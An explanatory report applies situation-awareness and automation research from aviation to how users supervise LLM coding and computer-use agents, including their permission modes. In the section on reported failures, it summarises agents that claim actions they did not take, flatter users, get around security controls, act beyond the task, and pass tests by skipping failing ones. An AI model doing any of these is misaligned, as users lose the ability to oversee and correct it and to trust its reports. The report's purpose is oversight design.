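# Keeping users aware of what LLM agents do for them: applying situation-awareness design to coding and computer-use agents

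## What does it mean to stay aware of what an agent is doing?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. An LLM agent uses such a model to plan and take a series of actions toward a user's goal, with ordinary software tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. People now give agents work with real consequences, such as changing a company's code or buying something with a stored card, and they are usually still responsible for the results. Keeping track of what the agent is doing is a version of a problem that human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined in pilots and control-room operators for more than forty years.

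### How an agent works

An agent runs as a loop. The model starts with a text that contains the user's goal, standing instructions from the developer and a description of the tools it may use. It chooses a next step, often as part of a short plan, and writes a request to use a tool, such as to open a page, run a command or replace a line in a file. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, such as an error message, the contents of a file or a screenshot. The model reads the longer text and chooses again. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply instead of another request, when it reaches a limit on time or steps, or when the user stops it.

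Suppose a user asks an agent for two museum tickets for Saturday afternoon. The agent opens the booking calendar on the museum's site and finds that Saturday afternoon is sold out. It could stop and ask, or it could choose Saturday morning or Sunday afternoon and continue to the payment page. The user didn't say what to do in this case, so the choice comes up partway through the task, when the user may be reading e-mail. Much of an agent's work is like this. The initial instruction determines only some of the steps, and each result can change the next one.

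A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests software. Most of its changes are made within a software project, where version control (a system that keeps earlier versions of every file) lets the user compare versions and restore old ones. Its commands can also have effects outside the project, such as deleting a database, installing somebody else's software or sending data over the network. A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop by clicking, typing and reading the screen. In any account that is open, it can do roughly what the user could do, such as send a message, cancel a booking or make a payment. These actions often change systems that belong to other people, and the user rarely has a list of the changes to inspect or a single way to reverse them all. The two kinds of agent overlap, because a coding agent may open a browser to test a web page and a computer-use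 agent may open a command line.

### Three levels of awareness

Knowing what is going on in a changing system is usually called situation awareness. The most widely used account of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening (level 1), understanding what it means for one's goals (level 2) and projecting what will happen next (level 3).

In the museum example, perception means noticing the facts on the screen. The agent is on the booking page, the calendar shows the 15th, and the basket shows two tickets and a total. Comprehension means relating those facts to what the user wanted. The 15th is a Sunday, and the total is higher than expected because the basket includes a special exhibition. A user can see the date without realizing it is a Sunday. Projection means anticipating the next few steps. The agent is about to press a button that charges the stored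 card, the tickets are not refundable, and a user who wants Saturday has to intervene now.

The same division applies to code. A user may perceive that the agent edited three files and that all the tests then passed. Understanding would mean noticing that one edit loosened the test that had been failing. Projection would mean foreseeing that the agent will now treat the bug as fixed and build further changes on the faulty code.

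In a slide presentation on automation, Endsley describes the difficulty as keeping track of both the state of the automation and the state of the system it controls. For the ticket buyer, these are the agent (is it still searching, is it stuck, is it treating Sunday as an acceptable substitute?) and the museum's site (what is in the basket, has the order gone through?). A user can know the state of one without knowing the state of the other. For example, a status line that reads "checking out" accurately reports what the agent is doing but not which date the tickets are for.

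### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who only supervise automation are slower and worse at noticing its failures and taking over than people who do the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In the loop, a person looks, decides, acts and sees the effect, and automation takes the person out of some or all of these steps.

The classic experiment is by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a car navigation task under one of five levels of automation, using an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. At the first level, the participant decided and acted alone. At the second, the system made suggestions and the participant decided. At the third, the system decided and acted if the participant consented. At the fourth, it acted unless the participant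 vetoed the decision. At the fifth, it did everything. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

Endsley and Kiris measured situation awareness and how long people took to make decisions after the failure. Lower awareness went with slower decisions, and the loss of awareness varied with how much control people had kept. Participants working with automation perceived the basic data about as well as those working by hand, but they understood less of what the data meant for the task. Inattention alone would not produce that pattern. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likeliest cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in information without having to do anything with it. The experiment is still relevant partly because its consent and veto conditions resemble arrangements that agent products now offer. However, a laboratory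 navigation exercise is much simpler to follow than an agent working in a large body of code, so the direction of the effect is a better guide to agent use than its size.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a later experiment that divided work between human and computer more finely. It split a task into four functions: monitoring displays to see the state of things, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Its ten levels of automation differ in whether the human, the computer or both perform each function.

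| Level of automation | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Action Support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| Batch Processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| Decision Support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

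An agent that buys tickets while its user watches fits the Supervisory Control row. If the user leaves the room, it fits the Full Automation row, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Thirty university students had to clear coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a display. The boxes differed in size and speed, and nobody could clear them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer gave the student full manual control three times, for a minute each, to imitate a failure. In the other two, the simulation froze at random moments while the experimenters asked what the student perceived, understood and expected.

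While the automation worked, students in Kaber and Endsley's study dealt with considerably more boxes under Action Support and Batch Processing, where they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, than under Manual Control. They also missed the most boxes under Manual Control. When students and the computer generated strategies together, the students dealt with fewer boxes than when they generated strategies alone.

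*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) appears to give a fuller account of the same experiment. Handing implementation to the computer helped most under normal conditions, but it also hurt recovery when the automation stopped. Awareness was higher, and workload lower, when the computer took over the selecting, so awareness does not fall steadily with each function that a machine takes on. Which function it takes seems to matter, but the experiment is too small to settle which, since sixty trials with simulated failures, spread over ten levels of automation, come to about six per level.

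### Why supervising is hard

Researchers usually give three causes for the out-of-the-loop problem, and each has a recognisable counterpart in work with agents.

Reduced vigilance is one reason people lose track of what an automated system is doing. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) drew on studies going back to 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She observed that making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reliability reduces vigilance further, because operators come to trust a machine that has always worked. Kaber and Endsley cite the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which killed everyone on board but one. The crew had not set the flaps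 and slats for take-off and relied on an automatic warning to catch such a mistake, but the warning system failed. An agent's screen is busier than a steady gauge, but most of the activity on it still calls for no response, and a user who has watched twenty bookings go well has little reason to check the next one closely.

Passive processing, the explanation that Endsley and Kiris favoured, concerns how people acquire their knowledge. People who plan, choose and act build up a picture of the situation as they work. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators mostly carry predictions and decisions about the process in their heads, with little raw data, and that this knowledge takes time to form. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation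 has had no such period, and so acts on minimal information. A user is in much the same position when an agent calls them back after forty minutes with a question about an error in a file they have never opened.

Poor feedback also reduces awareness, because automation can remove or hide the cues by which a person would have noticed trouble. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in which an engine gradually lost power while the autopilot compensated with the rudder. The pilot didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge calls this camouflage, because a controller that keeps correcting for a fault hides the trend until it is beyond control. Agents often correct for faults too. For example, an agent that cannot install a component may write a rough substitute and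 continue. Unless the interface shows the substitution, the user sees only a task that appears to have gone smoothly.

### The user as supervisor

Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to do the parts they could not automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails. Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need to do this well. The more advanced the system, the more may depend on the operator when something unusual happens.

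A person who buys tickets by hand has to read the calendar to click on a date, but a person who delegates the task to an agent doesn't have to. That user states the goal, watches, agrees or disagrees with what the agent does, and steps in if it goes wrong. Kaber and Endsley distinguish three such roles (supervising a controller, monitoring for critical events, and passively processing another's actions in order to accept or reject them) and regard people as ill-suited to all of them. A user of an agent may pass through all three in ten minutes. *AI and the ironies of automation*, written by a software practitioner, similarly applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which AI agents do the job and a human operator monitors them and may intervene.

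A machine is also difficult to check when it works faster than its supervisor. Bainbridge argued that a person cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". Users of agents are often left to make a similar judgement, concluding from a confirmation e-mail or passing tests that the agent did the task correctly.

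The tickets may be right, but that doesn't show that the user followed the purchase. In Endsley's model, awareness, decision and performance are separate stages, and a good outcome can follow from poor awareness whenever the automation is right or lucky. The agent may have clicked the correct Saturday only because the calendar opened on it. It may also have opened an account in the user's name or accepted terms that the user would have refused, and the user couldn't tell from two valid tickets. Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the coloured boxes also found higher awareness when the computer did the selecting, but only slightly better performance, so the task score was a poor substitute for asking people what they knew.

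A user can also be aware of a mistake but fail to stop it. They might see the wrong date, understand it, foresee the charge to the card, and still not find the stop button in time. Researchers who count only finished tasks would record a failure for this user and a success for the user who looked away and got the right tickets. They would have to ask or test both users directly to find out what each one knew.

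## Do design principles from aviation and process control fit LLM agents?

Human factors researchers have turned what they learned about pilots and operators into rules for designers. *Designing for Situation Awareness* (Endsley and Jones, 2025) gives a method for designing systems that keep people aware during complex and demanding work, and its second edition already contained 50 design principles. The book's advice on automation includes making automated actions observable, keeping the operator in control, supporting people's awareness instead of issuing decisions to them, and automating routine actions while leaving higher-level thinking to people. It also includes making modes easy to notice, where a mode is a state of the system that determines what it will do or may do without asking.

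### Endsley's principles

The principles are a response to what Endsley calls the automation conundrum. According to *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), her review of several decades of research, operators' awareness falls as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, and they are less able to take over when needed. Good design can reduce this effect, but Endsley does not expect it to disappear. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release about the review, she predicts that the conundrum will undermine performance and safety in many applications as long as success depends on human oversight.

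Endsley's (2018) slides, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, list interface advice under short headings. "Information salience" covers the "State of automation, modes, boundary conditions", where boundary conditions are the limits within which the automation works properly. "Mode transition support" means helping people engage the automation and cope when it unexpectedly returns control to them. Three more headings each come with a question the interface should answer: transparency ("Why is it doing what it is doing?"), understandability ("What is it doing?") and predictability ("What will it do next?").

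Air traffic control shows how a tool can support awareness without telling the user what to do. When two runways converge, a controller has to imagine where an aircraft approaching one of them would be on the path to the other. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from a European aviation project, explains that a display aid can do this projection and leave the controller to decide how to space the aircraft. A ground proximity warning system goes further and recommends a single manoeuvre to the pilot, and an automatic collision avoidance system takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. An agent could likewise show a user the available slots and their prices, recommend one, or buy it.

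The table pairs each principle with its closest counterpart in an agent interface. The fit ratings are based on reasoning, not on experiments with agents.

| Principle | Original purpose | Counterpart in an agent interface | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make modes and system states salient | Stop operators from misjudging what the automation will do | A constant display of what the agent may do without asking, and whether it is working, waiting or stuck | Good for permissions, partial for behaviour |
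| Support changes of mode | Help people to engage automation and to take over from it | A clear handover that includes the state of the unfinished task | Good, since the agent can usually wait |
| Make actions observable | Replace the cues that automation removes | A live view, a list of changed files, a receipt | Good for actions, weaker for reasons |
| Make behaviour predictable | Let people intervene before an error takes effect | A plan preview, a notice before a payment | Partial, since plans change with each result |
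| Keep the operator in control and in the loop | Preserve understanding and the ability to recover | Ways to stop, redirect and approve | Partial, since users delegate to free their attention |
| Support awareness instead of issuing decisions | Keep people judging the situation themselves | Alternatives and their consequences shown beside the agent's choice | Good for a few important choices, impractical for every step |
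| Automate routine actions and leave higher-level thinking to people | Preserve understanding and skill | An agent that fills in forms while the user chooses | Poor if taken literally |
| Keep automation simple | Improve understanding and reduce errors | Few settings, with the same effect everywhere | Partial, since a simple screen can hide complicated behaviour |

### Where agents differ from autopilots

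An autopilot has a limited set of things it can do, and a pilot can learn them all in training. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes automation, which stays within its program whatever happens outside, from autonomy, which adapts its decisions to the situation. LLM agents are mostly autonomous in this sense. A coding agent that lacks a tool for some job may write one, and the designer of its interface can't prepare an indicator for every such action. A user who sees the label "may edit files" knows what the agent is permitted to do, but not which of thousands of possible edits it will make. One of the questions Endsley wants operators to be able to answer is whether the automation is within its "programmed envelope". Nobody has defined that envelope for a general-purpose agent, so an interface can't show the user where it ends.

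People also give agents their goals in imprecise prose. A pilot who selects an altitude of 10,000 feet can compare that number with the altimeter reading. A user who asks for "two tickets for Saturday afternoon" has not said which Saturday, whether Sunday would do, or the most they would pay, and may not know until the choice arises. Cockpits have a milder version of this problem. Flight management systems, which steer an aircraft along a stored route, made navigation much more accurate, but Endsley lists misprogramming among the catastrophic errors they made possible. A crew can find a wrong entry by reading back what they typed. An agent, however, may misinterpret a request that was typed as intended, and the user cannot see this error unless the interface shows how the agent interpreted the request.

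The user of an agent is both its client and its supervisor. A pilot is trained and paid to watch the aircraft and follows procedures for doing so, whereas a person who hands over a booking usually wants to spend the time on something else. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standards, requires users to have an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks" at every level of automation, on the grounds that people cannot sustain awareness passively. Applied to every step of a ticket purchase, this rule would return to the user most of the work that the agent was supposed to do. But the user also has an authority that an operator generally lacks, and can look at the Sunday tickets and decide that Sunday is better.

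Agents have a large advantage over aircraft because their work can often wait. A pilot who has been out of the loop is slow to recover, which is dangerous when the aircraft is falling. A coding agent can stop for an hour while its user reads, and version control can restore the old files. However, someone still has to notice a reason to stop, and stopping cannot undo a sent message or a non-refundable payment. The advantage is therefore greatest mid-task and smallest when the agent takes an irreversible action.

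An agent's written descriptions of itself may also be wrong. A gauge can fail too, but it is physically connected to what it measures. An agent's explanation of why it chose Sunday is more text from the same model that made the choice. The answer to Endsley's question "Why is it doing what it is doing?" therefore reads well whether or not it is accurate. A designer can reduce the problem by separating what the agent reports from what the surrounding software records, such as the page that was open or the receipt the museum sent.

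Automated systems also differ in who decides what the user is told. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* reproduces an old ten-level scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 7, the computer acts and must then inform the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. An agent that acts alone and then chooses what to mention in its closing message is close to level 9, even though the message makes it look communicative. Keeping a complete record that the user can open would bring it down to level 8. Showing every payment automatically would bring it to level 7 for payments.

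### Leaving the thinking to people

The advice to leave higher-level thinking to people conflicts with the reason people use agents. Browsers could fill in an address long before LLM agents existed. People turn to an agent because it may be able to find out why a program crashes, or which of forty hotels suits a family with a dog. An agent that followed the advice, typing and clicking while its user did all the thinking, would be of little use.

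The advice may still apply even as machines improve at what they used to do badly, because automation does not just substitute for human work but also turns the person into a supervisor, according to *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology*. Since 1951, when Paul Fitts published a list of what people and machines each do better, designers have often given each function to whichever performs it better. By that rule, the machine's share grows as it improves, and a model that debugs better than its user should do the debugging. But the model's skill at debugging does not show that a user who has stopped debugging can still judge the repair.

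The reply also depends on how reliable the agent is. For a long time, agents may be reliable enough that users stop paying attention but not reliable enough to work unsupervised. Endsley illustrates this with cars. In 2017, Waymo's test vehicles drove 5,596 miles for each disengagement, an occasion when the automation stopped driving. American drivers in 2015 averaged about 490,000 miles per crash. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a disengagement is much less serious than a crash. Endsley argues that until such cars are safer on their own than human drivers, they need a driver who is alert and able to intervene, and thousands of uneventful miles prepare drivers poorly for that.

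The experiments don't fully support the advice either. The students in Endsley and Kaber's study were more aware when the computer did the selecting. They recovered worse from failures when it had been doing the implementing, which is the part that designers following the advice would automate.

Designers can better apply the principle to agents by dividing decisions according to who should make them rather than how much thought they take. Choosing Sunday instead of Saturday takes two seconds, but it depends on the user's plans and wishes, so the user should decide. Finding the cause of a crash may take hours of hard reasoning, and most users would gladly delegate it. Whether to fix the crash by removing a feature is also the user's decision. This approach agrees with a common criticism of levels of automation, that a job consists of many functions and each can be allocated separately at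 a given time. An agent might search the whole calendar and compare prices unaided, offer the user two dates, fill in the form, and leave the payment to the user.

Dividing the work this way protects users' control over the result better than it protects their understanding. Someone who delegates the debugging but keeps the decision about the feature still knows less about the code than someone who does both. The principle holds for choices about purpose, money and permission, but users who delegate technical reasoning lose some awareness, and an interface can reduce that loss but not eliminate it.

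### Working out what a supervisor needs to know

An agent produces far more text than anyone wants to read, so designers have to choose what to show the user. Endsley's method for deciding what a person needs is called goal-directed task analysis. An analyst, usually by interviewing experienced people, lists the goals of the job, then the decisions each goal requires, and then the information each decision requires at each of the three levels of awareness. The analyst ignores what existing screens show and starts with goals. Endsley explains that goals direct people's attention and determine how they interpret what they see.

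In the museum example, one goal is to visit at a suitable time, so the user must decide whether to accept the slot in the basket or have the agent look for another. The first row of the table lists what the user needs to know to decide, and the same procedure produces the other rows.

| Goal | Decision | Perceive | Understand | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at a suitable time | Accept this slot or look for another? | Date, time, number of tickets, slots that are sold out | This is a Sunday, because Saturday afternoon is full | Whether an exchange or refund will be possible |
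| Pay an acceptable price | Pay this total or remove something? | Total, fees, items in the basket | The special exhibition accounts for the higher price | What the card will be charged, and whether only once |
| Permit only what the purchase needs | Allow this account, these terms, this use of data? | Forms the agent is filling in, boxes it has ticked | The museum needs an e-mail address but not a newsletter subscription | What the museum will keep or send later |
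| Step in when necessary | Let the agent continue, redirect it or stop it? | Current page, last action, time since the last progress | Whether the agent is pursuing the request as the user meant it | The next irreversible action, and how soon it will come |

The last row is needed only because an agent is involved; a person buying tickets by hand would not need it. Endsley's general list of what teammates must know about each other includes goals, assigned tasks, plans, current status, ability to do the tasks, effects on other work and projected actions. The last row can be read as covering most of these, but "ability" is hard to fill in because the user has little way of knowing how well an agent can use this particular museum's website.

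Much of the table consists of comparisons, but the museum's page shows only the date in the basket, not the request for a Saturday. Showing the two side by side, with the day of the week spelled out, would help the user understand more than enlarging the date would. A designer can also use the table to decide what to leave out, such as each scroll and click or the agent's reasons for closing a cookie notice. Leaving these out is consistent with a rival account of awareness that Gao and colleagues describe, in which knowledge is spread across people and machines whose pictures of the situation need to be compatible but not identical.

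The method is hard to apply to agents. A controller's job is stable enough for an analyst to study for months, whereas the same agent may buy tickets one hour and reorganise a spreadsheet the next. Nobody can do a separate analysis for every request. Designers could instead do one analysis for each common kind of consequence, such as paying, sending, deleting or installing. The rows on permission and on stepping in would appear in all of them.

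### Checking the list against reported failures

An analyst's list may omit things that go wrong in practice, so it helps to compare it with failures that users have reported. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and left out cases where the agent was not capable enough. They read 120 posts themselves, then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and arrived at 23 categories in seven groups. A classifier, also built on a language model, found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. Against human labels it had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66, so it was seldom wrong about the failures it found but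 missed about a third.

The largest group, with 29.0% of instances, concerns resources and stopping. It includes agents that keep running without making progress (15.4%), use far more resources than the task warrants (9.1%) or stop before they have finished (4.5%). One user reported that an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The ticket table includes the time since the last progress, but it doesn't show what the agent itself is costing or whether a task was finished or abandoned. Both belong in the row on stepping in.

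Failures to follow instructions or plans make up another 26.8%. In about half of these, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in most of the rest it departed from a plan that the user had accepted or expected. The table compares the basket with the request, so it would show that the day was wrong, but not that the agent had agreed to check two museums and checked only one. The user also needs to see where the agent departed from the plan.

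In the misrepresentation cases (17.3%), the agent most often reported doing something it had not done. These cases expose a more serious gap in the ticket table, which lists the facts a user needs but not where they should come from. "Two tickets, Saturday, paid" is much less reliable in the agent's message than in the museum's confirmation, so every entry about the state of the purchase should come from the museum's site or the card company wherever possible.

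The permission row covers much of what the researchers call autonomy boundary failures (15.7%), such as acting outside the task or taking a consequential step without asking. It misses agents that get around a security control or pass work to other agents along with too much authority. Information leaks (2.5%) also fit this row if it covers what the agent gives to anyone, not only to the museum. Excessive confidence and flattery (6.8% with related failures) are a reason to add an entry for what the agent actually checked. In 1.9% of instances, the agent met a formal test without achieving the purpose, for example by marking a failing software test to be skipped. Only a user who compares the result with the purpose would notice.

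These percentages are shares of complaints on Reddit, mostly from coding communities, and they don't measure how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues showed this by surveying 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced such a failure, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The ranking by experience had practically no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). It also didn't match the failures participants recalled unprompted. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when first asked to describe a failure.

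The survey also found that people tended to expect the most serious categories of failure to be the hardest to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and expected noticeability across the 23 categories. Getting around security controls had the highest average severity, 4.24 out of 5. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they judged written scenarios, so the result shows what users expect to miss, not what they actually miss. Only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, but that figure may be low partly because some people didn't notice when it happened.

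If users are right about which failures are hard to see, the interface has to draw attention to the most serious ones, such as a bypassed control or an unrequested account, rather than just list facts on the screen, because users will have no reason to look for them. Mittal and colleagues recommend letting users preview consequential tasks in a dry run, organising an agent's actions by the user's goals instead of chronologically, and providing evidence afterwards, such as screenshots or short replays. Goal-directed analysis would lead to much the same advice, although the researchers did not build or test such an interface.

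They did find some support for borrowing from aviation. They looked for existing research on each category, and for nine categories the closest established term came from outside AI agent research. These terms included mode error and plan continuation error, in which a crew sticks to a plan that no longer fits the situation. For three categories, they found no established term in any field. One of these, an agent that keeps running without making progress, was among the most common failures in their survey (11 of 17 respondents had experienced it).

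### When and how to tell the user

Once designers know what information users need, they still have to decide when to give it and in what form. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design space for these choices, meaning a set of dimensions on which a designer can place each message a machine gives about its intentions.

The transparency dimension is based on Endsley's three levels. Level 1 messages give the machine's current state, level 2 messages give its goals, constraints and reasoning, and level 3 messages give its planned actions and their likely results. Another dimension is the scale of the task, which can be operational (an immediate action), tactical (a short sequence) or strategic (the overall aim). The last dimension is modality, the sense through which the user receives the message, usually sight, hearing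 or touch.

Three scenarios show how the dimensions combine. A delivery drone beeps as it descends (level 1, operational, auditory). A robot vibrates a device on a worker's body when it is ready to drill with them (level 2, tactical, touch). A self-driving car projects two routes onto the road before a trip, with their times and costs, so that the driver can choose (level 3, strategic, visual). People near these physical machines are likely to be paying some attention already, but the user of a computer-use agent may be in another window or another room. Whether the agent uses a line of text or a sound can then affect whether the user learns anything in time.

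For an agent, "opening the payment page" would be a level 1 message about an immediate action. "Saturday afternoon is full, so I chose Sunday" is level 2, and "the next step charges your card, with no refund" is level 3. An earlier scheme by Jessie Chen and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues summarise, puts the agent's goals at level 1 with its actions. That placement suits the ticket purchase better, because a user who sees from the start that the agent would accept Sunday can correct it before it fills in any forms.

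Li and colleagues suggest giving more reasoning and projection while a task is being planned or is unfamiliar, and brief status messages while it is under way. They would also hold level 3 messages until a lull in the user's work. This would spare the user many interruptions, but it can't apply to a payment, because the warning is only useful before the agent pays. Unlike a pilot, the agent can wait, so the simplest solution is to delay the payment until the user has time to read the message.

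They also propose systems that estimate a person's awareness during the work, partly from eye movements, and add detail when awareness drops. However, they treat gaze mainly as a sign of perception, and note that questioning people directly is a better way to measure understanding and projection. They stress that transparency does not guarantee awareness. A level 3 message contains a prediction, but the user may not read it, believe it or see what it means for Saturday.

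## Does the user know what the agent is currently allowed to do?

When an agent writes "The next step deletes the old records," its mode determines whether it has to wait for an answer before going ahead. A user who is mistaken about the mode may wait for the agent to ask permission when it isn't going to. Mode awareness means knowing which mode a system is in and what it will therefore do. Pilots of highly automated aircraft sometimes lack it, and human factors researchers have studied why since the late 1980s.

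### Mode errors in the cockpit

A mode error occurs when a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of a book on human error, treats it as a joint breakdown of person and machine. The person has lost track of the mode, but the error is possible only because the machine responds to the same input differently in different modes.

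In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods draw on studies of pilots in airliners with computerised cockpits to argue that flexible automation places extra demands on pilots. Each added mode gives pilots another way to do a task, but they must also choose among the modes, know how each one works, and keep track of which is active and what it is doing. Greater autonomy also appears to create new kinds of mode problem. Caps lock causes no trouble until the user types, but an autopilot keeps flying and can do something unexpected when nobody has touched it. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for an automated action that the user did not expect, and mode errors are a common cause.

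Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* names poor feedback and inadequate mental models of the automation among the main causes of mode errors. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what comes next. These roughly match Endsley's three levels of awareness. A user can identify the mode without understanding it, for example by reading "auto mode" correctly but not knowing that it lets the agent publish code.

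### The Strasbourg accident

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg hit a mountain about ten nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, its autopilot had two descent modes. In flight path angle mode, the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode, a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a push-button switched between them. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

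The crew intended to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute according to Aviation Safety Network, but the autopilot was following a command for 3,300 feet per minute. The A320 started down from 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later. At the intended rate, it would have lost only about 600 feet in that time. Some 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, but neither pilot corrected the descent.

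Investigators thought the crew had quite probably made a mistake over the mode or the displayed value, but they never proved it. They considered a fault in the control unit very improbable. They also found that the two pilots had communicated badly, left out required callouts and concentrated on the aircraft's lateral position. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the pilots.

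The display did label the active mode. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022, English text put online by the FAA) criticises the kind of label that modern aircraft used, because pilots had to look straight at small letters and numbers and interpret them, and a crew that only glanced at them could misunderstand the situation. The Commission did not expect training to remove the risk. After the accident, the display gained two more digits in vertical speed mode, so that the same command appears as "-3300".

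### Permission modes in current agents

The modes of an agent product mostly govern what the agent may do without asking. In some modes, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The table covers two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and one computer-use agent, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which operates a browser. The Claude entries are based on Anthropic's Claude Code documentation from November 2026 and its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* from August. The Codex entries are based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June and *权限*, the Chinese version of a page on permissions, from September.

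| Product | Mode | What the agent does without asking the user | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Reads project files and runs read-only commands | The user |
| Claude Code | Accept edits | Also creates, changes, moves and deletes files in the working folder | The user |
| Claude Code | Plan | Explores the project and writes a plan, normally without editing | The user, or a classifier for commands |
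| Claude Code | Auto | Reads and edits files in the working folder | A classifier |
| Claude Code | Don't ask | Read-only actions and anything the user has approved in advance | Nobody, because the software refuses the rest |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Almost everything | The user, unless the software refuses the action |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Edits files in the workspace and runs routine local commands | The user |
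| Codex | Auto-review | The same | A reviewer agent |
| Codex | Full access | Edits any file on the computer and uses the network | Nobody |
| Claude in Chrome | Manually approve | Nothing, or the steps of an approved plan | The user |
| Claude in Chrome | Automatically approve | Actions that pass an automatic safety check | The safety check, and sometimes the user |
| Claude in Chrome | Skip all approvals | Everything outside a fixed list of exceptions | The user, unless the action is prohibited in every mode |

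In the terminal, Claude Code users press Shift+Tab to cycle through modes, and the status bar shows a short label such as "auto mode on". Codex users change permissions with a control below the message box or, in the terminal, with the /permissions command. The /status command lists the folders in the workspace. Claude in Chrome users choose a mode from a drop-down menu on the message box.

Several of the labels are easy to misunderstand. In Claude Code, "accept edits" also covers deleting files. "Don't ask" mode refuses any action that would otherwise require asking the user, whereas clicking "don't ask again" on a request gives permission. Claude Code's settings file calls Manual mode "default", although most new sessions now start in auto mode. In Codex, "Ask for approval" lets the agent edit files in the workspace without asking. In the newer Claude in Chrome side panel, "Manually approve"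 means that the user approves every action, but in the older one it means that the user approves a plan and the agent then carries it out.

A user can also overestimate what a mode permits. Claude in Chrome does not make purchases in any mode, so a user who chooses "Skip all approvals" and leaves it to buy museum tickets may come back to find the tickets in the basket but not paid for.

Shift+Tab in Claude Code can lead to a traditional mode error. Pressing it in plan mode normally exits that mode, but if a finished plan is waiting for approval, pressing it approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first.

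### When the mode is not what the user thinks

A user who clicks "Always allow actions on this site" in Claude in Chrome gives the agent ongoing permission for that site, though a few kinds of action, such as downloading a file, still require a fresh approval. The user can revoke the permission on the extension's settings page, but has to remember that the permission exists.

Standing permissions are common among users of coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that permits anything in Python also lets the agent run scripts that delete files or send data over the network, so Anthropic regards it as practically equivalent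 to permitting every command. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures don't measure how many users have forgotten the permissions they gave.

Old rules can also leave a user with less protection in Manual mode than in auto mode for some commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that commands cannot avoid the classifier, and Claude Code restores those rules when the user leaves auto mode. If a user with an old rule that allows Python switches from auto to Manual to supervise more closely, Python commands run without a classifier check or a request to the user.

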